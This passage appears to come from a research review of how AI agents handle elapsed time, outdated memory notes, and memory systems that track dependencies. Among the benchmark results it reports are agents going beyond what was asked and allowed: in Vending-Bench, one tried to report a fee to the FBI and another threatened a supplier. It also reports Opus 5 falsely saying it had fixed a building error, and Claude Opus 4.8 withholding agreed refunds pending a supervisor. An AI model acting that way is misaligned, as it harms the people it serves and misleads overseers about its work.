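Without timestamps, the models couldn't see how much time had passed, and the best of the 18 scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models checked more often whether or not people wanted a check. They also checked more in longer conversations, so they may have been using the number of messages as a substitute for time. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned a specific timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

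A general reminder to consider elapsed time barely helped. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Training small open models on some of the scenarios produced large gains on the rest, so the skill seems learnable. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. The score measures agreement with people's preferences, and people may not prefer the choice with the best expected outcome.

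Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, looked at what newer models do once they know the date. In one conversation, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent's notes include instructions to fast beforehand and bring documents. The user comes back on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. Nothing in the notes shows whether the appointment took place. A good answer would suggest an ordinary evening or ask which event the user has in mind, rather than tell them to prepare for the check-up.

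The November 2026 study collected 940 responses from five models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, hy3 and qwen3-vl-plus. When the message didn't include the date, the four models that showed their reasoning looked at a clock tool in 105 of 112 conversations resumed after the event. The models still treated the event as upcoming in 42 of the 92 such answers that the researchers could classify.

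The models had usually noticed the problem. Among 346 answers with visible reasoning, 342 included a statement in the reasoning that the date had passed, and 116 of these still told the user to prepare. The researchers then supplied more of the information directly and compared matched conversations:

| Information supplied | Pairs compared | Treated the event as upcoming with only a clock tool | Treated it as upcoming with the information supplied |
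|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| A clock reading already in the text | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| Both dates and a statement that the event's date has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

The result in the last row is striking because four of the five models could already make this comparison, answering at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly. It fits Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which warnings prevented far more harm when they named the consequence as well as the hazard. In both cases the model had the relevant fact, or could easily get it, but acted on it much more reliably when the text also included what followed from it.

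The models differed a lot. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the mistake in none of its 21 scored answers, while its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made it in 21 of 25, so the problem may be disappearing quickly. When a clock reading was already in the text, mistakes rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day absence to 30 of 93 after 120 days, so a longer absence didn't make the mistake more obvious.

When the models were told that the date had passed, they sometimes made a different error and suggested that the event had taken place, though the user might have missed or moved the appointment. A word search found such wording in 102 of 189 answers, but it also picked up cautious phrasing. The conversations were artificial, in Chinese and all about planning an evening, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to other work.

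In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tried giving a model the elapsed time without writing it in the text. They converted the elapsed seconds into 31 values that adjusted the internal calculations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model. They left the original model unchanged and trained only an addition about 0.3% of its size. The model then had to choose one of four actions. For example, if stored data is valid for an hour, the model should reuse it after 30 minutes and refresh it after two hours.

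The model chose correctly in 93% of cases when given the correct elapsed time, and in 55% when the time was set to zero. When the researchers swapped in the elapsed time from another question, accuracy fell to 33%. Where the wrong time implied a different available action, the model chose that action about nine times in ten, so it was clearly using the time it was given but couldn't tell when that time was wrong.

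Ordinary timestamps in the text worked better still, at 99%, when the researchers trained the model to use them. Without that training, the model scored 37% with or without timestamps. A few lines of conventional code got every question right. The researchers recommend such code for simple expiry checks and say their results don't show a model tracking time by itself.

The easiest way to improve a long-running agent is therefore probably to have ordinary software calculate the age of its notes. The software could add "recorded eight days ago; idle servers usually stay idle for about 30 days; check before wiping" next to the note about server B. The model would still have to follow the advice, but it wouldn't have to check the date, calculate the note's age or identify why the age matters.

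More capable models also have trouble with timing when acting in a changing environment. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents household tasks such as running a device for a set time and then checking the room again. Of the 15 tasks with timing requirements, Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements on 10, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on 8. The agents often scheduled an action correctly, but the device or the room wasn't in the required state when the time came.

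In a simulated building task from the same study, Opus 5 knocked the supporting bricks about 7 cm out of place, reported that it had fixed the problem and still planned to put the next brick where the support used to be. GPT-6 Astra saw a structure drift by about 2 cm, treated this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. Both agents had looked again but didn't change their plans enough to match what they saw.

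### Running simulated businesses

Simulated businesses show how such mistakes develop over months. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model ran one vending machine with $500 and a daily fee of $2. It ordered products by email, and a supplier's confirmation included an expected delivery date. Most of the failures began on the morning of that date, when the agent assumed that the products had arrived and tried to stock the machine. The attempt failed because the products weren't there yet, though they might still come later that day.

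Waiting for the delivery email or checking the inventory again a few hours later would have fixed this. Instead, the agents looked for other explanations. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest average result, decided to close the business, then found that the daily fee was still being charged and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the products came, and spent weeks threatening the supplier with legal action. In another run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after it reread the delivery email and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt.

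The agents had treated a prediction as an observation. When the prediction failed, the delivery was most likely a few hours late, but they kept believing it had arrived and revised their other beliefs to fit. A full context window doesn't explain this well, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its window filled. Its final net worth averaged $2,218, well above the $844 of the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

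Models now handle much larger simulated businesses. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with about 14 times its starting money, but four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also simulated a year, with eight models and two kinds of agent software. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, ended with 27% of the average for three people with no online selling experience.

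Some of the losses in MerchantBench came from beliefs that the agents didn't recheck. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. This was never true in the simulation, because each product had its own demand, but the agent kept the belief in memory and followed it for months. Its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. The agent could have tested the belief by removing a few products and watching the sales of the rest.

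On day 282 of another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots in the shop. It noticed its mistake only after day 285 passed. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods in which it could act. Shi, Tao and colleagues found that it still had workable options. Cohen and Levesque's conditions allow an agent to give up a goal that it believes is impossible. An agent should check such a belief especially carefully, because once it stops trying, it is unlikely to come across evidence that it was wrong.

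*AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., October 2026) put models in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan to start. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of about 309,000 yuan, while a conventional program using fixed inventory rules finished with 211,000. GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 all finished below the program, with 92,000 to 148,000 yuan. But all 15 runs made money, which is a big change from 2025.

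Kimi K3 made a milder version of the 2025 agents' delivery mistake. On day 170 of one run, it saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total and tried to restock seven machines while an order was still on its way. The simulation rejected all 49 requests because the warehouse didn't have enough of the specific products requested. Kimi K3 then ended the day and waited for the delivery, as the 2025 agents should have done.

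An agent can recover from a mistake and still repeat it later. On day 163 of another run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three left. After the simulation rejected the requests, the model sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and recovered in the same way.

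## How outdated notes in memory lead to wrong actions

A rule for when to recheck a fact works only if the agent's note still shows where the fact came from and when. Before the agent reads a note, its memory software has usually extracted the note from a conversation, stored it with thousands of others, perhaps merged it into a summary, and retrieved it with a search. An outdated fact can go unnoticed at any of these steps. Even when the search also finds the correction, the model often acts on the old fact.

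### How a note gets into memory

Suppose the agent reads a message on day 7 in which the analytics team mentions that the team's nightly reports on server B now finish by 4 a.m. The message is about reports, but it implies that server B is no longer idle. Whether the message helps the agent on day 9 depends on what the agent's memory software does with it.

The first step is usually extraction, in which a language model picks out the facts worth keeping and writes each as a short note. From the analytics message, it might write "analytics reports finish by 4 a.m.", which is accurate but leaves out server B.

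Extracting facts also tends to lose their sources. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) tested six memory systems on 56 short invented histories and read every wrong answer about where a fact came from. Mem0 stores short extracted facts, and in 20 of its 27 errors the retrieved notes no longer contained the source. A-MEM keeps more of the original text, and the source was missing in 2 of its 8 errors. If a monitoring dashboard turns out to be broken, an agent can't tell which of its notes are affected unless they mention the dashboard.

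The software must then decide whether the new note replaces an old one, which requires recognising that both are about the same fact. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which office a politician held. One program matched full names exactly and overwrote the old version. When every statement used the full name, its search put the current version first for 97% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 17%, because the program didn't connect them with the earlier notes. Programs that could match short forms to full names scored 71% to 78%. Server names cause the same problem, since colleagues might call server B "the old reporting box".

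An outdated fact can also multiply once it is in memory. An agent that uses an old note may save the result as a new note, which *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) calls an echo. In one of its test cases, the question was how long a user had taken to finish reading a trilogy. Mem0's top five results were all repeats of an old wrong answer rather than the correction. If the software dates each note by when it was written, these repeats will also look more recent than they are. Later, the software may consolidate its notes by merging and summarising them, which is probably the least tested step. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, put together ten benchmarks for agent memory, none of which checks whether the notes stay consistent afterwards.

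### Why a search returns old notes

Most memory software searches by meaning. An embedding model turns each note into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The software does the same with the agent's query, treats the lists as vectors and compares the query q with each note n by cosine similarity:

sim(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The software then returns the notes with the highest scores, often the top five.

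If the agent searches for "is server B idle", the note "server B is idle" scores very highly because it has almost the same words. The note about analytics reports scores lower, even if it mentions server B. The score doesn't depend on whether a note is still true or when the agent wrote it.

In Murshed's example, an agent stores a note that the cyclist Peter Sagan is with the team Bora-Hansgrohe, and later stores another that he is with TotalEnergies. A question about his current team matches both notes about equally well, because both name Sagan and a team. Across 468 facts of this kind, the top result was outdated 53% of the time. Keyword search did slightly worse, at 59%.

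An obvious fix is to take the two most similar notes and put the newer one first. This raised the share of searches whose top result was current from 46% to 92.5%, but it left the old version in the results. Murshed had two language models answer questions from the search results, and one did worse after the fix than before. Murshed also compared two setups that returned the same top result for every question and differed only in whether outdated versions appeared further down. Without dates on the notes, the outdated versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other.

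Another approach gives newer notes a bonus:

score = sim(q, n) + λd^age

Here λ sets how much recency counts, and d, a number below 1, sets how quickly the bonus fades. With λ = 0.2 and d = 0.9 per day, the eight-day-old note about server B gets a bonus of 0.09 on day 9, and the two-day-old note about the reports gets 0.16. The old note still ranks above the newer one if its similarity is higher by more than about 0.08. In Murshed's test, a bonus of this kind put the current version first 78% of the time.

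A single value of d also treats all facts as if they aged at the same speed. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes, for example, how a six-month-old dentist appointment can still rank highly when a user asks about upcoming plans, while the user's one early mention of having ADHD ranks below thousands of newer notes. A bigger bonus for recency would help with the appointment but make the ADHD problem worse.

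### The STALE benchmark

The analytics message is an example of an implicit conflict, in which a new observation makes an older belief false without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known test of these conflicts. In its main example, a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The user never mentions cycling again, but the assistant should realise that they won't be cycling to work this week.

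STALE contains 400 such scenarios, which fall into two types:

- In Type I, both statements concern the same attribute. A user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
- In Type II, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as when a broken leg rules out a cycling commute.

Each scenario comes with three questions, for 1,200 in total. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. A false-premise question assumes the old belief still holds, for example by requesting a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". An everyday request, such as one for this week's commute plan, mentions neither cycling nor the injury, but a good answer depends on the injury.

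Language models wrote the statements and turned them into conversations, and human experts reviewed and edited every scenario. Chao and colleagues then placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, by icedreamc, rather than the paper.

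| Model | Overall | Direct, Type I | Direct, Type II | False premise, Type I | False premise, Type II | Everyday, Type I | Everyday, Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 |
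| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.6 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |

Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of outdated Type I beliefs when asked directly, but took the change into account in only 39% of everyday requests. The false-premise questions were much harder still. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the outdated premise most of the time, though it passed 92% of the direct questions for Type I. People often give agents instructions that contain such premises. On day 9 the manager might write "since server B is free, go ahead and wipe it", and the only source for that premise may be the agent's own report from day 1.

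Most of the models had the whole history in their input, so a failed search can't explain their mistakes. Chao and colleagues examined the two Qwen models' attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input. While reading the new conversation, the models gave little attention to the old one. They seemed to compare the two only when a question came up, and correct answers tended to go with relatively more attention to the new conversation. This is a correlation in two fairly small models, but it fits how heavily the answers depended on the question's phrasing. A model that detected the conflict while reading wouldn't depend so heavily on how the question was later phrased.

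LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, rarely updated outdated notes. When new evidence arrived, it retrieved the three most similar stored notes, which included the outdated one 60.5% of the time, but it judged only 3.3% of these outdated notes to need updating. The old and new notes therefore stayed in memory together. For everyday requests, the search returned the new evidence in 68% of cases, but 79% of the answers in those cases still failed. For false-premise questions, 99% of the answers failed even though the new evidence was there.

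*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not (2026)* explains why a final check of the answer often misses this kind of mistake. Such a check usually verifies each claim in a draft. A commute plan that includes a cycling route may never state that the user can cycle, so there is no false claim to find. Similarly, a script that wipes server B doesn't state the assumption that server B is idle.

Some of STALE's labels are debatable. In one Type II scenario, a user has settled into life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by the dry heat. The benchmark treats this as a move away from Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Gemini models may also have had an advantage, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers, although the grading agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. Neither problem seems big enough to explain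 why most of the scores are so low.

### Scores from later in 2026

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports further STALE scores, for Type II only. The study turned each scenario into a story in which an agent leaves a team, four teammates change the shared information, and the agent comes back. With the study's basic memory setup, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B 28.3% and DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 22.1%. The study's repair raised these scores to 88.8%, 52.3% and 54.4%. CUPMem, a prototype by STALE's developers, also raised the scores a lot.

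The new format is probably easier, so these numbers don't show that models improved between May and September. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the original Type II questions, and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash is unlikely to be that much better. Goel and colleagues also ran STALE, but they used their own prompts and grading, and they warn against comparing their scores with published ones.

Other tests suggest that newer models than those in Chao and colleagues' table are also better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on 541 cases in which a user's stored memories conflict and nothing settles which is right. The models were better at spotting the conflict than at expressing suitable doubt or asking the user. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a company blog post about a benchmark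 called Memora, calls frontier models' results on months of changing information "humbling" and lists Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 among the models it spot-checked. Much stronger models have come out since and may well do better.

### When the agent has the right value and doesn't use it

Issuing the wrong refund is more serious than answering a question wrongly. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests how agents use their memories in customer support, IT operations and personal-assistant work. In the hardest tasks, a user agrees on something in one session, such as the amount of a partial refund, and changes it in a later one. In a third session, the agent has to use a tool to carry out the updated agreement. The researchers checked that the value appeared only in the agent's memory, and agents without memory succeeded in at most 5% of these tasks.

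With memory that searches by similarity, GPT-4.1 mini had the latest value among its retrieved notes in 55 sessions but failed to act on it in 25 of them (45%). With a cruder keyword search, the failure rate was 53%, so a considerably better search made little difference.

The 45% figure is probably a little too high. The researchers measured use by searching the agent's tool calls for the value, and a manual check of 100 cases found seven in which the agent had used the value but the search missed it. The failures also weren't all equally bad. Sometimes the agent chose the old value or averaged the two, but sometimes it asked, which may be the best response when two notes disagree.

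If an agent can succeed only by finding the right note and then using it, its success rate is

P(success) = P(finds the note) × P(uses it, once found)

If a search finds the right note in 80% of tasks, and the agent uses that note 30 out of every 55 times it is found, the agent succeeds in 44% of tasks. A perfect search would raise this only to 55%, while always using the right note when it is found would raise it to 80% with the same search.

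The two probabilities aren't independent, though. An agent is more likely to use the right note if the outdated one isn't next to it, as Murshed's comparison showed. Removing the outdated note can therefore help a lot, whereas only moving the current note higher in the results may help very little. Mishra and Mishra's results for other memory designs support this. Across three models and three kinds of work, agents using similarity search succeeded in 30% to 95% of the tasks with changed facts. Agents with a store that overwrote old facts succeeded in 70% to 100%, and those with a summary that a language model rewrote after every session succeeded in 80% to 100%. For GPT-4.1 mini, adding similarity search to the fact store made results worse, because the search brought the old values back.

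Claude Sonnet 5 showed a milder version of the pattern on one set of customer support tasks, succeeding on 75% with similarity search and 100% with either the fact store or the summary. One weakness of overwriting is that it depends on extraction. When the researchers replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model, success on IT tasks that needed several facts dropped from 100% to 40%, because the model failed to record some of the facts.

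When facts had changed, giving the agent the full transcripts of earlier sessions worked about as well as overwriting the old facts, but it cost more. On simple customer support tasks, a session cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the fact store and $0.00126 with full transcripts. Mishra and Mishra found that, per extra dollar, the best alternative in each kind of work improved success 2.7 to 3.9 times as much as full transcripts did. The extra cost is tiny and would hardly matter for an irreversible action, but a two-week job may produce more transcript than fits in the context window.

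### Old notes that look new

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied what makes a model follow an outdated note. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 300 scenarios in two suites. Each scenario offered three actions, and they rotated the order so that a model couldn't gain by favouring one position.

In the Benefit suite, the model needs its memory to act at all, for example to book a user's usual airline. When the stored airline was outdated, the models chose it 92% to 100% of the time. Following the note was reasonable, because nothing in the text suggested that the airline had changed. But an outdated note led to worse results than having no note. The models guessed right about a third of the time without a note and were almost never right with an outdated one.

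The Safety suite is a better test of judgement. A calendar entry gives the right meeting room, Room B, while a stored note gives Room A. Hu and Ramachandran made the note look more and more current over four levels, and measured how often each model followed it:

| Model | Plain outdated note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
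| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The largest model always ignored a plain outdated note but always followed the version that looked most current. The experiment tested all 16 combinations of four features: the note's label, its date, the authority of its source and its position in the text. Dating the note later than the calendar entry made the 8B model 56 percentage points more likely to follow it, compared with 26 points for the 0.6B model. A gap of one day was enough to produce this effect, and a longer gap added little. Removing the label that marked the text as a note added 23 to 39 points, while an official-sounding source added only 11 to 14.

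The larger models were also better at reading dates when tested on that alone. They may have been easier to mislead because they understood the false date, though the study can't establish this.

An old note can get a new date when an agent tidies its memory. If the agent rewrites "server B is idle" on day 8, the software may stamp the note with day 8, making it look newer than a server reading from day 7 that showed the analytics jobs. Storing the date of the original observation separately would prevent this.

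Newer notes can be right, so models should not distrust them as a rule. If the user had said, after someone filled in the calendar, that the meeting was moving to Room A, the note would be right and the calendar out of date. The Safety suite is designed so that the calendar is right, but a real agent has to work out whether a recent note records a recent event or only copies older information.

Hu and Ramachandran also compared ways of presenting the conflict. When the old and new items appeared side by side and unmarked, the models chose correctly 37–49% of the time. Adding the source and time to each item raised this to 72–79% for the two smaller models and 90–95% for the two larger ones. When the outdated item was removed before the model saw it, the models chose correctly 95–100% of the time. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source helped little and made results worse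 in some settings.

The study has two big limits. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that run long jobs, and nothing in the study shows that the trend with size continues beyond that. The models also read fixed text instead of using live tools, so the "calendar" was a dated line in the prompt that they couldn't recheck. Three Llama models gave partly similar results, and the 8B version followed the outdated airline note every time. The three smaller Qwen models also followed the same wrong text more often when it was presented as a document than as a memory, so an outdated company wiki like Amazon's could have the same effect.

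### Are these tests too artificial?

Like Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, these tests include the hazard on purpose, so they can't show how often agents encounter it in ordinary work. Much of the material is also invented. Language models wrote STALE's conversations, which contain one conflict each and are mixed in with other people's conversations. Mishra and Mishra's users follow scripts, and Hu and Ramachandran generated their scenarios from templates.

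This objection applies less to Murshed's study, which uses facts that really changed and takes the dates of those changes from Wikidata, a public database, though the sentences about them still come from templates. Hu and Ramachandran also tested their models on two existing collections of misleading documents, where the models followed the wrong information 81% to 94% of the time on average. The closest evidence from real work is Takase's review of its own agents, which usually had the relevant rule or fact in their text when they failed.

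A more serious objection is that the agents in the tests usually had no way to check whether their notes were still true. Only the user knows which refund they agreed to or whether their leg has healed, but an agent can check server B in a minute. The tests probably overstate the danger for facts an agent can easily look up, provided that it does. They may understate the danger for a two-week job, which can involve dozens of changes with nobody there to ask whether the server is still idle.

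### Distrusting notes that are still good

An agent could avoid every outdated note by ignoring its memory. In one test, Xiong and colleagues included an agent that started with an empty memory each time it returned. It rejected all the invalid information and had none of the valid information, yet its overall accuracy was 96% to 98%. An agent can therefore score well on a memory test even if it has kept nothing.

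Ding and Wu measured both errors in the same six memory systems. Some of their test histories contain a valid correction that the system should accept. Others contain a rumour, a distraction or a weak challenge that should not change the system's existing belief.

| Memory system | Failed to accept a valid update | Failed to keep a good memory |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| Cognee | 25.0% | 11.6% |
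| LangMem | 36.6% | 33.0% |
| Graphiti | 41.1% | 33.9% |
| MemoryOS | 45.5% | 33.9% |
| Mem0 | 71.4% | 45.5% |

A better design can reduce both errors at once, since Mem0 was the worst both at accepting updates and at keeping good memories, while A-MEM did well at both. The choice between the two best systems, A-MEM and Cognee, depends on how much harm each error does. If one note in ten has changed, A-MEM avoids 0.1 × (25.0 − 8.9) = 1.6 more outdated notes per hundred than Cognee, but loses 0.9 × (14.3 − 11.6) = 2.4 more good ones. A-MEM is then the better choice if an outdated note does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a lost one. With only 56 histories, the difference in lost memories could easily be due to chance.

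In a small side test of Mishra and Mishra's refund tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% even with the full transcripts, while the three models in the main study completed all of them. It quoted the right amounts but declined to pay because the record "traces back only to my own confirmation messages", and asked for a supervisor's approval. It didn't doubt what the user had said, but it had no evidence that anyone with authority had agreed to it. The benchmark counts this distrust as failure, though it might be sensible for a real company, since someone who renegotiates a refund over several chats could be a fraudster.

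The harm an agent does by disregarding a good note depends on the note. If the agent holds a refund for a supervisor, the customer only waits longer, but if it loses a restriction that still applies, it can do real damage, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

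## Memory systems that track why a note is believed

When the operations staff announce that their dashboard is broken, most of the memory systems described so far cannot connect the announcement to the note that server B is idle, or to the migration plan that relies on that note. Several systems from 2026 address this with ideas from truth maintenance. They store each note with its source, its time and the notes it depends on, so that a change in one note can propagate to everything that depended on it, including notes that share no words with it.

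Doyle's system got these links from the program that drew the conclusions. An agent's memory usually has to extract them from ordinary conversation, using a language model that misses some links and may invent others.

### How Tether works

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system called Tether and tests it on an assistant that publishes software packages, datasets and similar objects. The assistant may publish an object only if it passes verification. Each check uses resources, so remembering old results saves work.

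In one case, a user pasted a document showing that the library grouse used the model aspen, and that aspen was signed with the key onyx. The assistant checked all three and recorded in memory that they passed. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentioned that somebody had revoked onyx. Six sessions after that, the user asked the assistant to publish grouse. With ordinary memory, the assistant found the note that grouse had passed and published it without rechecking it. Every note had been true when written, and a search for "grouse" was unlikely to return a message about onyx.

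Tether handles such a case in two stages:

1. **Writing.** After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten related notes, and records new facts and verdicts. With each verdict, it lists the exact versions of the things the verdict rests on, which are usually in front of it at that moment. It may record a pass only if the verification tool returned one.
2. **Reading.** When the agent retrieves its notes, ordinary code follows the links through the whole memory. It treats an item as bad if the item's own check failed or is unsettled, or if the memory mentions a newer version of it. A verdict that rests on a bad item, directly or through other items, reaches the agent as "unsettled" instead of "passed". This takes well under a millisecond and no call to a model.

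The agent sees neither the links nor the reason for the change. It has a standing instruction not to publish based on an unsettled verdict, so it runs the check again. Tether leaves the stored verdict unchanged because it works out the verdict's status each time the verdict is read. If a later check shows that onyx is valid again, the old verdict on grouse counts again.

Tether is designed for versions of software and data, but the server B story fits it with little change. The table shows what the agent would get on day 9 in two versions of the story:

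| Note from day 1 | Rests on | If staff reported a broken dashboard | If another team moved in unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dashboard works | Nothing else | Failed | Passed |
| Server B is idle | The dashboard | Unsettled | Passed |
| Wiping server B is safe | Server B is idle | Unsettled | Passed |

In the first version, the model that writes the memory only has to record on day 5 that the dashboard has failed, without connecting the failure to server B. In the second, Tether has nothing to follow, and the agent wipes the server. The analytics team's message about nightly reports on server B would help only if the model inferred from it that the server was in use.

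Tether also treats every link as necessary. If the model listed both the dashboard and a colleague's login as reasons for believing that server B was idle, Tether would withdraw the belief as soon as either failed. Doyle's system could record that either reason was enough. The difference hardly matters when the server takes a minute to check.

### Tether's results

Wang and colleagues built a generator called Fallout, which produces long histories in which something fails far from the objects that depend on it. The main test covered software, research and manufacturing, with 60 such histories and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, with its reasoning mode off, wrote the memories and made the decisions.

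Of 1,364 objects that no longer passed because something they depended on had failed, the agent published 844 (62%) when its memory had no links and 4 (0.3%) when the same memory had them. Without links, the share it published rose with distance from the failure, from 55% of objects one link away to 71% of those three or more links away.

A more careful agent couldn't have fixed this from its notes alone. When the agent relied on an old verdict without a check, it published 645 of 657 objects if its retrieved notes didn't mention the failed item, and 199 of 318 if they did. In the first case, the notes would have looked the same if nothing had failed. The agent still published 25% of the failing downstream objects when both it and the writing model had the entire memory, so a larger context window isn't a good substitute for links.

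With Tether, the agent made 2.54 checks per request, compared with 4.05 when it checked everything and 1.08 when it had no links. With two existing memory systems, A-Mem and Graphiti, it published about 9% of the failing downstream objects, but it saved little work because it rechecked most objects. With Mem0, it made fewer checks than with Tether but published 42% of the failing downstream objects.

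### Other ways to use the links

CUPMem, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, corrects outdated beliefs when new information arrives. It updates a structured record of the user's situation and searches for other beliefs that the change affects, so the memories the agent later retrieves should already be correct. Unlike Tether, it doesn't depend on links recorded beforehand. In a comparison by Xiong and colleagues on 60 STALE cases, CUPMem scored 80.6% and their own system, TRACE, scored 58.9%, but CUPMem used about two million tokens per case, four times as many as TRACE.

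*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory system that gives each note one of four labels: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. Suppose an agent noted that a hotel had rooms, concluded that it was a good choice and planned a trip around it. If the hotel then sells out, the first note becomes superseded, the conclusion needs verification, and the plan becomes historical only. The system's search favours active notes for questions about the present and older ones for questions about the past. However, the test of PACMI supplies the links between notes, so the system doesn't have to find them.

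Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, focus on finding the right links between beliefs. Two notes about the same meeting can be independent, and a meeting time can depend on a flight that the meeting note never mentions. Their system, StateGraph, first collects possible links, then uses a model to judge whether the second belief in each would still hold if the first no longer did and all other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the second belief wouldn't hold, and weak if the first only lends it some support.

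When a belief fails, StateGraph marks beliefs that strictly depend on it as outdated unless other evidence supports them, and marks weakly dependent beliefs as uncertain. In one example, a customer corrects a parcel's delivery address, which invalidates the courier label, the delivery estimate based on the label's route, and a queued email announcing that estimate. The note that the parcel contains a handwritten gift message stays valid.

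TRACE applies the idea to an agent that rejoins a team after an absence. It saves the agent's view of the shared work when the agent leaves and later compares it with everything the others changed. One model step flags changes that might undermine an old note, and another confirms or rejects each flag. TRACE also checks that the note has a known source, suits the current task and is something the returning agent may use. On a test with conflicting information from teammates, TRACE made available 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected 98% to 99% of the invalid information. It had no consistent advantage on a test where the team stated its changes explicitly.

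*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Progression of States, in which the agent updates an explicit description of the current world after every step. The description includes a source and a confidence level for each condition and relation. The agent also keeps one list of what it still has to find out and another of what it still has to do. In the server migration, "is server B still idle?" could stay on the first list until the agent looked. Before an update becomes final, a separate check tests it for conflicts with recent observations and for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed.

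| System | When it acts | Main test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | When the agent reads a note | Failing downstream objects published, gpt-6-luna (lower is better) | Same memory without links: 62% | 0.3% |
| CUPMem | When it writes a note | 60 STALE Type II cases, a Qwen model | TRACE: 58.9% | 80.6% |
| PACMI | When new evidence arrives | 300 questions, DeepSeek-v4-pro | Memory in the style of A-Mem: 90% | 99% |
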